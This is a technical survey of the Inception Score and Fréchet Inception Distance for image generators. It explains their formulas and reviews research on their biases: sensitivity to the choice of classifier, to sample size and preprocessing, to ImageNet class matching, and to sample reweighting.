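# Biases of the Inception Score and Fréchet Inception Distance: feature extractor, sample size and preprocessing

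## How the Inception Score and FID are computed

Researchers use the Inception Score (IS) and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID) to grade image generators, which are models that produce new pictures from random noise. Both metrics depend on Inception-v3, a neural network trained to name the objects in photographs. To score a generator, a researcher uses it to produce tens of thousands of images, runs each one through Inception-v3, and condenses the outputs into a single number. A better score means a higher IS or a lower FID.

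Generators are evaluated indirectly because there is no single correct image to compare each output with. A photo classifier's prediction can be checked against the test photo's label, but a generator asked for a dog can return any of countless acceptable dogs. Researchers want the generated images, as a collection, to look as real as the real ones and vary as much.

When models assign an explicit probability to every possible image, a standard statistical test is to prefer the one that gives the highest probability to real images not used in training (Barratt and Sharma, 2018, *A Note on the Inception Score*). Many generators don't provide this probability. A generative adversarial network (GAN), in which a generator trains against a second network that tries to tell its images from real ones, produces only samples. *GANs Trained by a Two Time-Scale Update Rule* (Heusel, Ramsauer and colleagues,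 2017), which introduced FID, points out that even when researchers can estimate the probability, the result depends heavily on assumptions about noise, and single images can dominate it.

People can also judge generated images by eye. For *Improved Techniques for Training GANs* (2016), Salimans, Goodfellow and colleagues paid annotators on Amazon Mechanical Turk to separate generated images from real ones. The results varied with the setup of the task and the annotators' motivation. They also changed drastically when annotators got feedback on their mistakes, which made them better at spotting flaws. The team proposed the Inception Score as an automatic substitute and found that it correlated well with human judgement.

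### One image through the network

Inception-v3 works on images of 299 × 299 pixels with three colour values per pixel, a total of 268,203 numbers. The scoring program therefore has to resize a generated image of, say, 256 × 256 pixels before passing it to the network, and poorly implemented resizing can add artefacts known as aliasing.

*Rethinking the Inception Architecture for Computer Vision* (Szegedy, Vanhoucke and colleagues, 2015) describes the remaining steps. Successive layers of small filters slide across the image. As the grid of positions coarsens from 35 × 35 to 8 × 8, the number of measurements at each position grows from 288 to 2,048. The network then averages each of the 2,048 measurements over the 64 positions, which produces a list of 2,048 numbers called the image's Inception features. Because of the averaging, the list records how strongly a pattern is present but not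 where it is in the image.

One more layer turns features into class predictions. For each of 1,000 object classes the network computes a weighted sum of the 2,048 features, adds a constant, and gets a raw score $z_k$. A function called softmax converts the raw scores into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_{i} e^{z_i}}$$

The 1,000 classes come from ImageNet, a collection of about 1.2 million labelled photos on which the network trained. IS uses the 1,000 class probabilities, while FID uses the 2,048 features computed just before them. The two are closely related. Kynkäänniemi, Karras and colleagues (2022) stress in *The Role of ImageNet Classes in Fréchet Inception Distance* that only the weighted sum separates the features from the raw class scores.

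Researchers reuse a pretrained Inception network rather than retraining it for each evaluation. Salimans and colleagues used a copy in a file dated 5 December 2015, and Kynkäänniemi and colleagues still downloaded the same file seven years later.

### The Inception Score

The network assigns 1,000 class probabilities, $p(y|x)$, to each image $x$, and $p(y)$ is the average of those predictions over all generated images. Salimans and colleagues wanted an image with a clear object to produce a confident prediction, with most of the probability on few classes. They also wanted the images to differ from each other, so that the average prediction spreads over many classes.

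Entropy puts a number on "spread". For a set of probabilities $p$ it is

$$H(p) = -\sum_k p_k \ln p_k$$

It equals zero when one class has all the probability, and reaches its maximum, $\ln 1000 \approx 6.9$, when all 1,000 classes are equally likely. The score also needs a way to compare two sets of probabilities, and for this it uses the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL}(p \,\|\, q) = \sum_k p_k \ln \frac{p_k}{q_k}$$

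This is zero when $p$ and $q$ are identical and grows as $p$ puts weight on classes that $q$ considers unlikely. It is not symmetric, so swapping $p$ and $q$ generally changes the value. The Inception Score compares each image's prediction with the average prediction, averages the result over images, and exponentiates:

$$\mathrm{IS} = \exp\Big(\mathbb{E}_x\, \mathrm{KL}\big(p(y|x) \,\|\, p(y)\big)\Big)$$

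The exponential is there only to make the values easier to compare. Take the logarithm and split the fraction inside the KL divergence, and the two wishes reappear:

$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p(k|x) \ln p(k|x) \;-\; \mathbb{E}_x \sum_k p(k|x) \ln p(k)$$

The first term is minus the average entropy of the single predictions. In the second term only $p(k|x)$ depends on the image, and its average over images is $p(k)$ by definition, so the term (with its minus sign) becomes the entropy of the average prediction. Hence

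$$\ln \mathrm{IS} = H(y) - H(y|x)$$

where $H(y)$ is the entropy of the average prediction and $H(y|x)$ is the average entropy of single predictions. Barratt and Sharma give the proof and note that this difference is the mutual information between image and class: how much uncertainty about the predicted class disappears once you know which image you have.

Suppose the Inception Score used only two classes, dog and cat. Half the generated images get probabilities of 0.9 for dog and 0.1 for cat, and the other half get the reverse. The average prediction is an even split, with entropy 0.693, while each single prediction has entropy 0.325. The difference is 0.368, so the score is $e^{0.368}$, or about 1.44. If the network were certain about every image, the score would be exactly 2. If the generator made only dogs, all at 0.9, the average prediction would equal every single prediction and the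 score would fall to 1, even if the dogs looked realistic. The score is therefore like an effective number of classes, and with ImageNet's 1,000 classes it ranges from 1 to 1,000.

In practice, $p(y)$ is an average over however many images the researcher has. Salimans and colleagues advised using a large number, such as 50,000, because part of the score measures diversity. Researchers usually split those 50,000 images into ten groups of 5,000, compute a score for each group, and report the mean and standard deviation.

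### The Fréchet Inception Distance

The IS formula does not use real images. Heusel and colleagues named this as its drawback and introduced FID to fix it. They run generated images and a reference set of real images through Inception-v3, then measure the distance between the two distributions of features.

Comparing clouds of points in 2,048 dimensions is hard to do completely, so FID summarizes each cloud by its mean and covariance. The mean $m$ lists the average value of each of the 2,048 features. The covariance $C$ is a 2,048 × 2,048 table whose diagonal holds the variance of each feature (the standard deviation squared). The entry in row $i$ and column $j$ is positive when features $i$ and $j$ tend to be high in the same images, negative when one tends to be high where the other is low, and zero when they have no linear relation. Since the table is symmetric, it holds about 2.1 million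 distinct numbers.

A Gaussian, the bell curve extended to many dimensions, is fully determined by its mean and covariance. FID treats both clouds as Gaussians and computes the Fréchet distance between them. The distance is much older than image generators. Wu (2026), in *A Brief History of Fréchet Distances*, traces it to a 1957 paper by the French mathematician Maurice Fréchet on comparing probability distributions, and credits D. C. Dowson and B. V. Landau with the formula for Gaussians in many dimensions. With subscript $r$ for real and $g$ for generated images, it reads

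$$\mathrm{FID} = \|m_r - m_g\|^2 + \mathrm{Tr}\big(C_r + C_g - 2\,(C_r C_g)^{1/2}\big)$$

The first part is the squared distance between the two means, which is the sum of the squared differences for each feature. In the second part, $\mathrm{Tr}$ is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The power ½ is a matrix square root, the matrix that gives $C_r C_g$ when multiplied by itself. Taking the square root of each entry would give a different result. Some papers, such as *Sample-Optimal Estimation of the Fréchet Inception Distance* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026), write the root as $(C_r^{1/2} C_g C_r^{1/2})^{1/2}$, a symmetric version with the same trace. The full formula gives the squared Fréchet distance, which is what people report as FID.

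With a single feature, the formula shrinks to something one can do by hand. The covariance is then just a variance, $\sigma^2$, and the trace part becomes $\sigma_r^2 + \sigma_g^2 - 2\sigma_r\sigma_g$, so that

$$\mathrm{FID} = (m_r - m_g)^2 + (\sigma_r - \sigma_g)^2$$

Suppose the feature has mean 0 and standard deviation 1 on real images, and mean 0.5 and standard deviation 2 on generated ones. The means contribute $0.5^2 = 0.25$ to FID and the standard deviations contribute $(1-2)^2 = 1$, for a total of 1.25. Most of this comes from the generated images varying too much.

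The same number is also the smallest average squared gap that can be achieved by pairing every real value with a generated one. For two bell curves, the best pairing keeps the values in order, so a real value $z$ goes with $0.5 + 2z$. The gap is then $0.5 + z$, and its average square is 1.25. Fréchet defined this minimum, which is now called the squared Wasserstein-2 distance.

If the features were all uncorrelated, FID would be the sum of 2,048 such one-feature distances. The matrix square root accounts for correlations between features. Suppose two features have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 in both real and generated images, but their correlation is 0.8 in the real images and zero in the generated ones. Each feature taken alone would give a distance of zero, but the full formula gives 0.42. Combining features wrongly can therefore raise a generator's FID even if each feature has the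 right mean and standard deviation.

To compute the FID, Heusel and colleagues took the mean and covariance of all the training images and of 50,000 generated ones. This is the plug-in estimator, which uses the sample mean and covariance in place of the true ones. Its average value depends on the number of images used, an effect called finite-sample bias.

Bińkowski, Sutherland and colleagues (2018), in *Demystifying MMD GANs*, proposed the Kernel Inception Distance (KID) partly to avoid that. It uses the same 2,048 features but fits no Gaussian. A function called a kernel scores the similarity of two feature lists $a$ and $b$:

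$$k(a,b) = \Big(\tfrac{1}{2048}\, a \cdot b + 1\Big)^3$$

Here $a \cdot b$ multiplies the lists entry by entry and adds up the products. KID is the average similarity between pairs of generated images, plus the average similarity between pairs of real images, minus twice the average similarity between a generated and a real image. This is the squared maximum mean discrepancy, the "MMD" of the paper's title. The estimate doesn't pair any image with itself, which makes it unbiased, meaning that over repeated draws it averages to the true value at any sample size. Because of the cube, KID also responds to differences in skewness, which a mean and a covariance do not capture.

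### From two scores to one headline number

Heusel and colleagues tested FID on CelebA, a dataset of celebrity portraits. They damaged the photos in six ways, including adding noise, blur, black rectangles and a growing share of unrelated ImageNet pictures, and increased the damage in steps. FID rose at each step. The Inception Score (IS), which they converted to a distance for the comparison, fluctuated, stayed flat or, in the worst case, moved in the wrong direction. This contrast may be less reliable than it looks, since IS did better in a similar test by Bińkowski and colleagues. Whatever the experiments show, IS can't measure how closely a generator matches the real images, because its formula doesn't use them.

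FID has displaced IS as the main metric for image generation. Dufour, Efros and Pérez (2026), in *The FID Lottery*, call it "the de facto arbiter of image generation" and observe that the central claim of a recent paper usually rests on this one number. Xu and Wang (2026) put their FID of 1.11 in the full title of *An End-to-End Latent-Rollout Approach*. The abstract of Unneberg, Wang and colleagues (2026), *Scalable Beckmann Maps Improve One-step Generation*, reports an FID of 1.6 for a generator that makes each image in a single pass through its network. Some papers still report IS alongside FID. Xu and Wang give their IS (282) in brackets after the FID, and *One-Step Generative Modeling via Training Dynamics Action* (2026) tabulates both.

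Two papers that both report "FID" may have computed slightly different quantities, because the formula leaves several choices open. Inception-v3 is the conventional network, but the same calculation works on any network's features. *Unifying Distributional Training for One-Step Visual Generation* (2026) reports a combined figure from six feature spaces alongside the usual FID and IS. The choice of summary also matters, because entropies, a mean with a covariance, and a kernel each keep different information about the same outputs.

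Papers also sample images differently. Heusel and colleagues compared 50,000 generated images with the whole training set, while Kynkäänniemi and colleagues drew 50,000 real images at random from theirs. *Few-Step Generation via Data-Space Iteration* (2026) balances its 50,000 generated images across the ImageNet classes, while Xu and Wang pick the classes at random. Preprocessing comes before these steps and covers how a program resizes each image and which file format it uses to store it.

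## What the Inception Score rewards

A generator can raise its Inception Score only by making the classifier more confident about each image or by spreading its images more evenly over the 1,000 ImageNet classes. The score does not penalize identical images within a class, and an image has to resemble a real photo only enough for the classifier to recognize its class.

### One image per class

A generator could store one picture for each of the 1,000 ImageNet classes and return them in rotation. If Inception-v3 assigns every picture to its class with certainty, each prediction has zero entropy, while the average prediction is uniform, with entropy $\ln 1000$. Then $\ln \mathrm{IS} = \ln 1000 - 0$, so the generator gets 1,000, the highest possible score, despite having no variety within any class.

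*Training Discriminative Models to Evaluate Generative Ones* (2018) raises this objection, and Heusel and colleagues prove a version of it for small samples. A set of $m$ images cannot score above $m$, and a set of up to 1,000 reaches that limit if each image comes from a different class and the classifier labels them all correctly and with certainty. Barratt and Sharma point out that a generator that had memorised suitable training photos would also score extremely well, so they ask researchers to report separate evidence that their generators have not done this.

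Researchers can push an ordinary generator toward becoming such a generator. Brock, Donahue and Simonyan (2018) did this in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* with BigGAN, which generates images of whichever ImageNet class the user requests. Their "truncation trick" redraws any random input value that exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold gives cleaner images that look more alike. If the researcher requests all classes about equally often, $H(y)$ stays near its maximum at every threshold, so only the classifier's confidence can change the score. Brock and colleagues write that IS "does not penalize lack of variety in class-conditional models".

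Diffusion models, which produce an image by removing noise in many steps, have a similar control called guidance. At each step the model estimates the noise twice, once with the class label and once without. Guidance adds $w$ times the difference between the two estimates, which makes the features of the class stronger in the image. *Classifier-Free Diffusion Guidance* (2022) tested values of $w$ from 0 to 4. The table compares the two controls, with image sizes in pixels (px).

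| Generator | Setting | IS | FID |
|---|---|---|---|
| BigGAN-deep, 256 px | no truncation | 171 | 6.9 |
| BigGAN-deep, 256 px | truncated to match the IS of real photos | 233 | 8.1 |
| BigGAN-deep, 256 px | truncated for the highest IS | 317 | 27 |
| Diffusion model, 128 px | no guidance | 82 | 7.3 |
| Diffusion model, 128 px | $w = 0.3$ | 158 | 2.4 |
| Diffusion model, 128 px | $w = 1$ | 298 | 7.9 |
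| Diffusion model, 128 px | $w = 4$ | 421 | 21.5 |

Real ImageNet photos have an IS of about 233 at 256 pixels and about 166 at 128 pixels, and both controls can raise a generator's IS far above these values. A little guidance improves both IS and FID, but more guidance keeps raising IS while making FID worse.

A toy example by Barratt and Sharma shows why this happens. Each "image" is a single number drawn from one of two overlapping bell curves centred at −1 and +1. The best possible classifier is most confident about numbers far from zero, so the generator with the highest score outputs minus infinity and plus infinity equally often. A generator that draws uniformly between −100 and 100 also scores higher than the true distribution. In the same paper, they suggest treating the score of real held-out photos as, in some sense, an upper bound for generators, but BigGAN exceeded it within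 the year.

Generated images can match the IS of real photos without being a good substitute for them as training data. In *Classification Accuracy Score for Conditional Generative Models*, Ravuri and Vinyals (2019) trained classifiers on generated images and tested them on real ones. With images from BigGAN-deep, top-1 accuracy fell by 27.9% compared with training on real data. In their experiments, neither IS nor FID predicted how well a generator would do on this test.

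### Images with no ImageNet class

ImageNet has classes for wigs and shower caps but none for human faces, so the Inception Score of a perfect portrait generator depends on incidental details such as how many people wear wigs. Suppose for simplicity that the classifier assigns probability 1 to "wig" for every portrait with a wig, and gives all other portraits the same prediction, spread over other classes. If a tenth of the people in the real portraits wear wigs, a perfect generator scores 1.38. A worse generator that puts wigs on half of its people scores 2, and one that never draws a wig scores 1.

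Measured values are about as low. In *RankGAN* (2018), real CelebA portraits score 2.51, and generated ones between 1.54 and 1.91. The ranking within that narrow range was partly sensible, since IS rose over three stages of training while FID fell and the faces became sharper. But in a second test, where generators filled in the masked centre of a face, the version with the highest IS (2.28) had the worst FID of the five compared.

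CIFAR-10 is a less obvious mismatch. Its 32 × 32 pixel photos fall into ten classes, such as bird, cat and truck, and most of these have similar classes in ImageNet. Salimans and colleagues first tested the score against human judgement on this dataset. Barratt and Sharma listed the ten classes that Inception-v3 predicts most often for it. Some fit well (airliner, container ship, moving van), but the list also includes milk can and fox squirrel. Birds may account for some of the fox squirrel predictions. *An Improved Evaluation Framework for Generative Adversarial Networks* (2018) ran 5,000 CIFAR-10 birds through the network, and the most common prediction was fox squirrel, at 10.1%.

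The classifier is also unsure about these images. Barratt and Sharma measured the average entropy of its predictions in bits, where each extra bit doubles the number of classes it is in effect choosing between:

| Images | Average entropy (bits) | Equivalent to an even guess among |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet validation photos | 1.97 | 4 classes |
| CIFAR-10 training photos | 4.66 | 25 classes |
| Random pixels | 6.51 | 91 classes |

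By this measure, real CIFAR-10 photos are closer to random pixels than to ImageNet photos. This is partly because ImageNet divides cats and dogs into many breeds, so the classifier spreads its probability for a blurry cat over several of them. *Activation Maximization Generative Adversarial Nets* (2017) concludes that neither half of the formula works as intended on CIFAR-10, and argues that the score measures diversity there. This is nearly the opposite of its behaviour with BigGAN, where diversity within a class had no effect on the score.

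To fix this, Barratt and Sharma recommend using a classifier trained on the kind of image being generated. For CelebA, *Uncertainty in Neural Processes* (2020) built one with 16 classes from four yes-or-no labels: male, black hair, smiling and young. Brock and colleagues trained one on JFT-300M, a set of 300 million labelled photos, to score generators trained on the same data. Real JFT photos score about 51 on it. Such scores can rank generators of the same kind of image, but the 51 can't be compared with the 233 for ImageNet, and a score based on 16 classes can't exceed 16.

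### Other classifiers and optimised images

Even with the images held fixed, the score changes with the copy of the network. Barratt and Sharma scored the same 50,000 CIFAR-10 training photos and 50,000 ImageNet validation photos with three networks that are almost equally accurate:

| Network | Accuracy on ImageNet | IS, CIFAR-10 | IS, ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inception-v2, TensorFlow | 75.6% | 11.24 | 63.0 |
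| Inception-v3, PyTorch | 77.2% | 9.74 | 63.7 |
| Inception-v3, Keras | 77.7% | 10.85 | 65.9 |

The CIFAR-10 score differs by 11.5% between the two copies of Inception-v3, and the ImageNet score by 3.5%. They argue that differences of this size could account for many published improvements. They attribute the gap to the networks' weights, the numbers a network learns in training, which vary from one training run to the next. But the copies also come from different software libraries, so the experiment does not completely isolate the effect of the weights. FID also depends on which copy of the network is used.

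The scores in the ImageNet column are oddly low. An average entropy of 1.97 bits and an even spread over 1,000 classes would give a score of about 255, and later papers report about 232 for the validation photos. The comparison between networks may still hold, but the absolute values shouldn't serve as a benchmark. Barratt and Sharma also found that the most common code for IS used a version of the network with 1,008 outputs instead of 1,000. Chong and Forsyth (2019) prove in *Effectively Unbiased FID and Inception Score and where to find them* that IS is biased downward in small samples, so splitting the images into groups also lowers the score a little.

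Barratt and Sharma generated images specifically to get a high Inception Score. Their program starts with an image of random pixels and a target class. It changes every pixel by 0.001 in whichever direction makes the classifier more confident in that class, and repeats this step 100 times. Each new image targets the next class, through all 1,000. The resulting images score 986 out of a possible 1,000.

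Barratt and Sharma then applied the same treatment to more picture-like images, generated by a GAN trained on CIFAR-10. The altered images scored 900, when published generators scored around 10, but looked no more natural than before. Images altered to mislead a classifier are called adversarial examples, and Salimans and colleagues had warned when they proposed IS that optimising it directly would produce them. Barratt and Sharma worry that the same problem could develop more slowly if researchers use IS to choose settings or decide when to stop training, and so drift towards images that suit the classifier. Their experiment shows that the score can be gamed, but not that any researcher's generator has drifted this way.

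### Agreement with human judges

To compare the score with human judgment, Salimans and colleagues showed annotators an equal mix of real CIFAR-10 photos and images from their best generator. The annotators correctly labelled 78.7% of the images as real or generated, where guessing would give 50%. When the researchers kept only the top 1% of generated images by Inception Score (presumably by each image's term in the average), accuracy fell to 71.4%.

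So images that the score favours were somewhat harder to tell from real ones. This supports the half of the formula that concerns single images, but not the half that concerns variety, because a person looking at one picture can't tell whether the generator repeats itself. The test also used only one generator, so it couldn't show that IS ranks different generators correctly. And the annotators were easier to fool than the researchers, who labelled more than 95% of the images correctly and suspected that the annotators were unfamiliar with CIFAR-10 or poorly motivated.

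To check IS for comparisons between generators, Salimans and colleagues removed parts of their method one at a time, scored each variant, and judged that the scores matched their own impression of the images. Variants that had partly collapsed, producing nearly the same image over and over, scored relatively low, and real photos scored highest. This is fair evidence that IS could detect gross failures in the generators of 2016. Salimans and colleagues recommended it only as a "rough guide" for models trained by some other criterion.

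### Current use on ImageNet

In papers from 2025 and 2026, IS usually appears beside FID in tables for generators trained on ImageNet. A typical table, in *Pixel-Space Diffusion via Observation Operators* (2026), also lists precision (roughly, the share of generated images that fall within the range of real ones) and recall (the share of real images that fall within the range of generated ones). Earlier models in that table have IS values from 265 to 311.

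The objections above are weaker in this setting. The generator draws the same 1,000 classes that the classifier was trained on, so a confident prediction usually means a recognisable object. Other metrics reported alongside IS can reveal a loss of variety that IS misses. *Should We Skip Diffusion?* (2026) reports two models with the same IS but FIDs of 6.81 and 7.27, so readers can compare them on FID as well. Some papers use IS for just what it measures. *Mitigating Diffusion Model Hallucinations with Dynamic Guidance* (2025) treats it as a sign of whether images clearly belong to some class, since malformed objects make the classifier less confident.

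IS and FID also often agree at the weaker end of the scale. In *Stochastic Self-Guidance for Training-Free Enhancement of Diffusion Models* (2025), ordinary guidance lifts one model's IS from 125 to 258 and cuts its FID from 9.41 to 2.15.

A higher IS is much harder to interpret at the top of the scale. In *Representation Fréchet Loss for Visual Generation*, Yang, Geng and colleagues (2026) ran the leading generators through one shared pipeline. All the existing generators scored between 257 and 319, above the 232 of real validation photos. One of the paper's own experimental variants reached 399, while its FID worsened from 3.31 to 7.71. Yet when people had to choose between generated and real images, they chose the real photos more often, even against the best generator in the study. An increase from 280 to 300 is therefore little evidence of greater realism, since it moves the score further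 from that of real photos.

Readers also need to check that two scores come from the same code before comparing them. *Information-Theoretic Classifier-Free Guidance with Adaptive Schedule Optimization* (2026) evaluates two models with two different Inception pipelines, one of which leaves out the constants that the network's last layer normally adds to the class scores. Scores from the same pipeline can be used to check whether a change improved a model, but a difference in IS between the two models may come from the code.

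## How ImageNet classes shape FID

A portrait generator's FID depends heavily on seat belts, bow ties and other objects that, unlike faces, have an ImageNet class. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues cut one face generator's FID by two thirds just by changing which of its images they counted, although the chosen images did not look obviously better.

### From features to class scores

In matrix form, the last step from an image's features $f$ to its raw class scores $z$ is

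$$z = Wf + b$$

where $W$ is the 1,000 × 2,048 table of weights and $b$ the list of constants. Mathematicians call this an affine map. A researcher could also compute the Fréchet distance on the class scores, where each mean becomes $Wm + b$ and each covariance becomes $WCW^{\top}$. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues did this for training snapshots of StyleGAN2, a GAN from the chip company NVIDIA. The distance on class scores correlated almost perfectly with the ordinary FID.

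The affine map alone doesn't guarantee this. Since $W$ has only 1,000 rows, the features can change in at least 1,048 independent directions without altering any class score. Those directions could in principle encode details of a face. The correlation suggests that little of the difference between these snapshots lay in them, though Kynkäänniemi and colleagues warn that other generators might behave differently.

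The Inception network is trained to reduce a loss that depends only on its class probabilities, so training doesn't encourage it to keep information that doesn't help with classification. If two faces differ in a way that never helps to separate ImageNet classes, the network can give them the same features.

Label smoothing, which Szegedy and colleagues introduced in the Inception-v3 paper, may strengthen the effect. Classifiers usually train towards a probability of 1 for the correct class. Label smoothing takes a small share of that probability, say 0.1, and spreads it over all the classes. According to *When Does Label Smoothing Help?* (2019), this pulls the features in a network's second-to-last layer towards a template for the correct class and makes them equally distant from the templates for the other classes. In Inception-v4, a successor to Inception-v3, the features of tench (a fish)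 and poodles blended gradually into each other without smoothing, but smoothing virtually erased that gradation.

*Label Smoothing is a Pragmatic Information Bottleneck* (2025) tested how much irrelevant information remains in a network's features. It trained networks to classify the object in CIFAR-10 photos that also contained an unrelated handwritten digit. A second model then predicted the digit from those features, and was much less accurate when the first network had been trained with label smoothing. Neither paper examined the copy of Inception-v3 used for FID, so they support the explanation only indirectly.

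Kynkäänniemi and colleagues also doubt that 2,048 numbers can capture what people notice in a picture. The feature spaces known to track human perception use about 6 million numbers per image, partly because they record where each pattern occurs. But nobody could estimate a reliable covariance for that many features from a realistic number of images.

### Texture and local shape

ImageNet classifiers may also rely on different visual cues than people do. Geirhos, Michaelis and colleagues (2018), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are biased towards texture*, tested this on convolutional neural networks (CNNs), the family that includes Inception-v3. They made 1,280 images that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a cat with elephant skin. Among answers that matched either the shape or the texture, people's answers matched the shape 95.9% of the time. Answers from GoogLeNet,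 the first Inception network, matched the texture 68.8% of the time, and those from ResNet-50, another common ImageNet classifier, did so 77.9% of the time.

The preference for texture over shape seems to come mostly from the training data. When Geirhos and colleagues trained ResNet-50 on ImageNet photos repainted in the style of random paintings, the share of its answers based on shape rose from 22% to 81%. Hermann, Chen and Kornblith (2019), in *The Origins and Prevalence of Texture Bias in Convolutional Neural Networks*, traced part of the preference to the common practice of training on random crops, which often cut off an object's outline.

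Hermann and colleagues also tested whether the network's internal features retain information about shape. A simple classifier using features from the last layer of ResNet-50 before its final averaging step could identify the shape in 66.2% of the mixed images and the texture in 80.9%. Accuracy on shape was lower after the averaging. FID uses features from just after the same kind of averaging step.

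Burgert, Stoll and colleagues (2025), in *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture*, dispute the original finding. They point out that the mixed images have texture across the whole background as well as the object, which favours texture answers. The people in the experiment also gave their answers by clicking on silhouettes, which may have nudged them towards shape. Burgert and colleagues instead removed one cue at a time from ordinary photos and measured how much accuracy ResNet-50 and human participants kept:

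| Change to the photo | ResNet-50 | People |
|---|---|---|
| Smooth away texture | 80% | – |
| Shuffle a 3 × 3 grid of pieces (overall shape) | 83% | – |
| Shuffle a 6 × 6 grid of pieces (local shape) | 28% | 76% |

They conclude that these networks rely mainly on local shape, meaning the outlines of small parts. But the treatments weren't equally strong. By their measures, a nearly identical smoothing filter left about 52% of the texture, while the 6 × 6 shuffle left only 18% of the shape information. This difference could explain some of the gap between 80% and 28%.

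Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) criticise both approaches in *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond*. They found that people often can't make out the texture in the original mixed images. Agreement between raters was 0.29 for texture and 0.73 for shape, where 1 is perfect agreement. They also argue that Burgert and colleagues don't fully account for fine texture.

Whether the local cue is texture or the outline of a small part matters less for FID, because these classifiers depend on small-scale detail either way. ResNet-50 kept most of its accuracy when the layout of the picture was scrambled. If Inception-v3 is similar, FID may only slightly penalize a generator that gets hair and fabric right but misplaces an ear. None of these experiments measured FID, so this effect is plausible but not demonstrated.

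### Which parts of an image affect FID

To find out which parts of an image affect the score, Kynkäänniemi and colleagues had to get around the fact that FID has no value for a single image. They computed the mean and covariance for 50,000 real photos and 49,999 generated ones, and then added one more generated image with features $f$. With $N = 50{,}000$, the statistics of the generated images become

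$$m_g' = \frac{N-1}{N}\,m_g + \frac{1}{N}\,f$$

$$C_g' = \frac{N-2}{N-1}\,C_g + \frac{1}{N}\,(f - m_g)(f - m_g)^{\top}$$

They computed FID from these updated statistics and used calculus to find how much it would change if the network's response to the new image changed slightly. Just before the final averaging, that response consists of 2,048 grids of 8 × 8 values, one grid $A^k$ for each feature. The importance of feature $k$ is the average squared derivative over its grid:

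$$\alpha_k = \frac{1}{64}\sum_{i,j}\left|\frac{\partial\,\mathrm{FID}}{\partial A^k_{ij}}\right|^2$$

The sum $\sum_k \alpha_k A^k$ is then an 8 × 8 map, which they enlarged and laid over the image. Because the network averages each grid, the derivative for a given feature is the same at all 64 positions. The map therefore shows where the influential features are active. It can't show whether a region raises or lowers FID, since squaring removes the sign.

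They applied this to StyleGAN2 portraits from a model trained on FFHQ, a collection of face photos. The most sensitive regions were typically outside the face. These regions matched where an object from the network's most likely ImageNet class would be, such as a seat belt across the chest or a mortarboard on the head, although the calculation doesn't use the class predictions. Averaged over 50,000 portraits, FID was also more sensitive to the surroundings than to the face. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues use the term "fringe features" for these weak responses to content outside the intended subject.

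The maps were more sensible for images of cats, since ImageNet has several cat classes. They showed most of the sensitivity on the cat and some on background objects such as a washbasin. The problem therefore depends on how well the subject of the images matches the ImageNet classes.

As a check, they split the pixels of each image into a more important and a less important half and added noise to one half. FID rose more when the noise was in the important half, so the maps are probably not just an artefact of how they were drawn.

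Two other groups repeated the mapping. One of them, Stein, Cresswell and colleagues (2023), also found in *Exposing flaws of generative model evaluation metrics* that Inception's sensitive regions in portraits were mostly outside the face. In bedroom images they fell on a single object, and even in ImageNet photos they didn't cover the whole scene. ConvNeXt, a newer classifier trained on a larger version of ImageNet with more classes, behaved similarly. Stein and colleagues conclude that a better classifier doesn't solve the problem, which they attribute to training on class labels.

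*Revisiting the Evaluation of Image Synthesis with GANs* (Yang et al., 2023) found the same focus on microphones, hats and sunglasses in convolutional networks, whether or not they were trained with labels. Networks with other designs responded to wider areas. The narrow focus may therefore be partly due to the network's design, and the maps alone can't separate this effect from that of the labels.

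### Matching the most likely class

If FID depends heavily on ImageNet classes, it should fall when the generated images are spread across the predicted classes in the same proportions as the real ones. Kynkäänniemi and colleagues first tested this using only each image's most likely class, called the Top-1 class. They counted how many of 50,000 real photos fell into each class, then drew images from the generator until the counts matched, discarding any whose class already had enough.

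On FFHQ, FID dropped by 11.3%, from 5.30 to 4.70. On four other datasets (cats, cars, places and dogs), it fell by 8.4% to 10.7%. The generator did not change, so any improvement could only come from the selection.

If the selected images were really better, the Fréchet distance should also fall when computed on the features of other networks. On FFHQ it fell by 8.5% with ResNet-50, which was also trained to classify ImageNet, but by only 0.7% with both SwAV, which was trained without labels, and CLIP, which was trained to match images to captions.

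Yang and colleagues (2023) repeated the experiment on FFHQ with a publicly available StyleGAN model. FID fell from 2.81 to 2.65, or 5.7%, which is well beyond the variation between repeated runs. They also measured the distance with three other ImageNet classifiers. It fell by 3.8% with ResMLP but didn't fall with ConvNeXt or RepVGG. Matching Inception's classes therefore doesn't improve the score on every network trained on ImageNet labels. The effect seems to depend on the particular network, and the experiment doesn't explain why.

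### Reweighting the images

Top-1 matching ignores everything except the most likely class, so Kynkäänniemi and colleagues went further and optimised the selection directly. They generated 250,000 candidate images and gave each one a weight $w_i$, which determines how much it counts. The weighted mean and covariance are

$$m_g(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i f_i}{\sum_i w_i}$$

$$C_g(w) = \frac{\sum_i w_i\,(f_i - m_g(w))(f_i - m_g(w))^{\top}}{\sum_i w_i}$$

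and the program looks for the weights that give the lowest FID when these replace $m_g$ and $C_g$ in the formula:

$$\min_w \; \mathrm{FID}\big(m_r, C_r, m_g(w), C_g(w)\big)$$

All weights start equal. The program typically adjusts them in about 100,000 small steps, which takes around 48 hours on one graphics processor. It then treats the weights as probabilities and draws 50,000 images from the candidates, allowing repeats.

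Suppose a feature is 1 when a portrait shows a seat belt and 0 otherwise. If belts appear in 10% of real portraits but only 4% of generated ones, this feature alone would add about 0.014 to FID. Counting each generated portrait with a belt 2.67 times as much as one without raises the weighted share to 10% and reduces the contribution to zero, although the faces are no better. The real optimisation does this for all 2,048 features and their correlations at once.

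The table shows the FID before and after, and how much the Fréchet distance changed in the features of the other networks. The last column gives the change in KID.

| Images | FID before | FID after | Change in FID | ResNet-50 | SwAV | CLIP | KID |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFHQ faces | 5.30 | 1.78 | −66% | −37% | −13% | −4% | −88% |
| Cats | 8.25 | 3.05 | −63% | −42% | −9% | −11% | −88% |
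| Cars | 5.65 | 2.11 | −63% | −33% | −10% | −5% | −87% |
| Places | 12.96 | 3.59 | −72% | −39% | −17% | −11% | −96% |
| Dogs | 10.25 | 5.92 | −42% | −17% | −6% | −5% | −94% |

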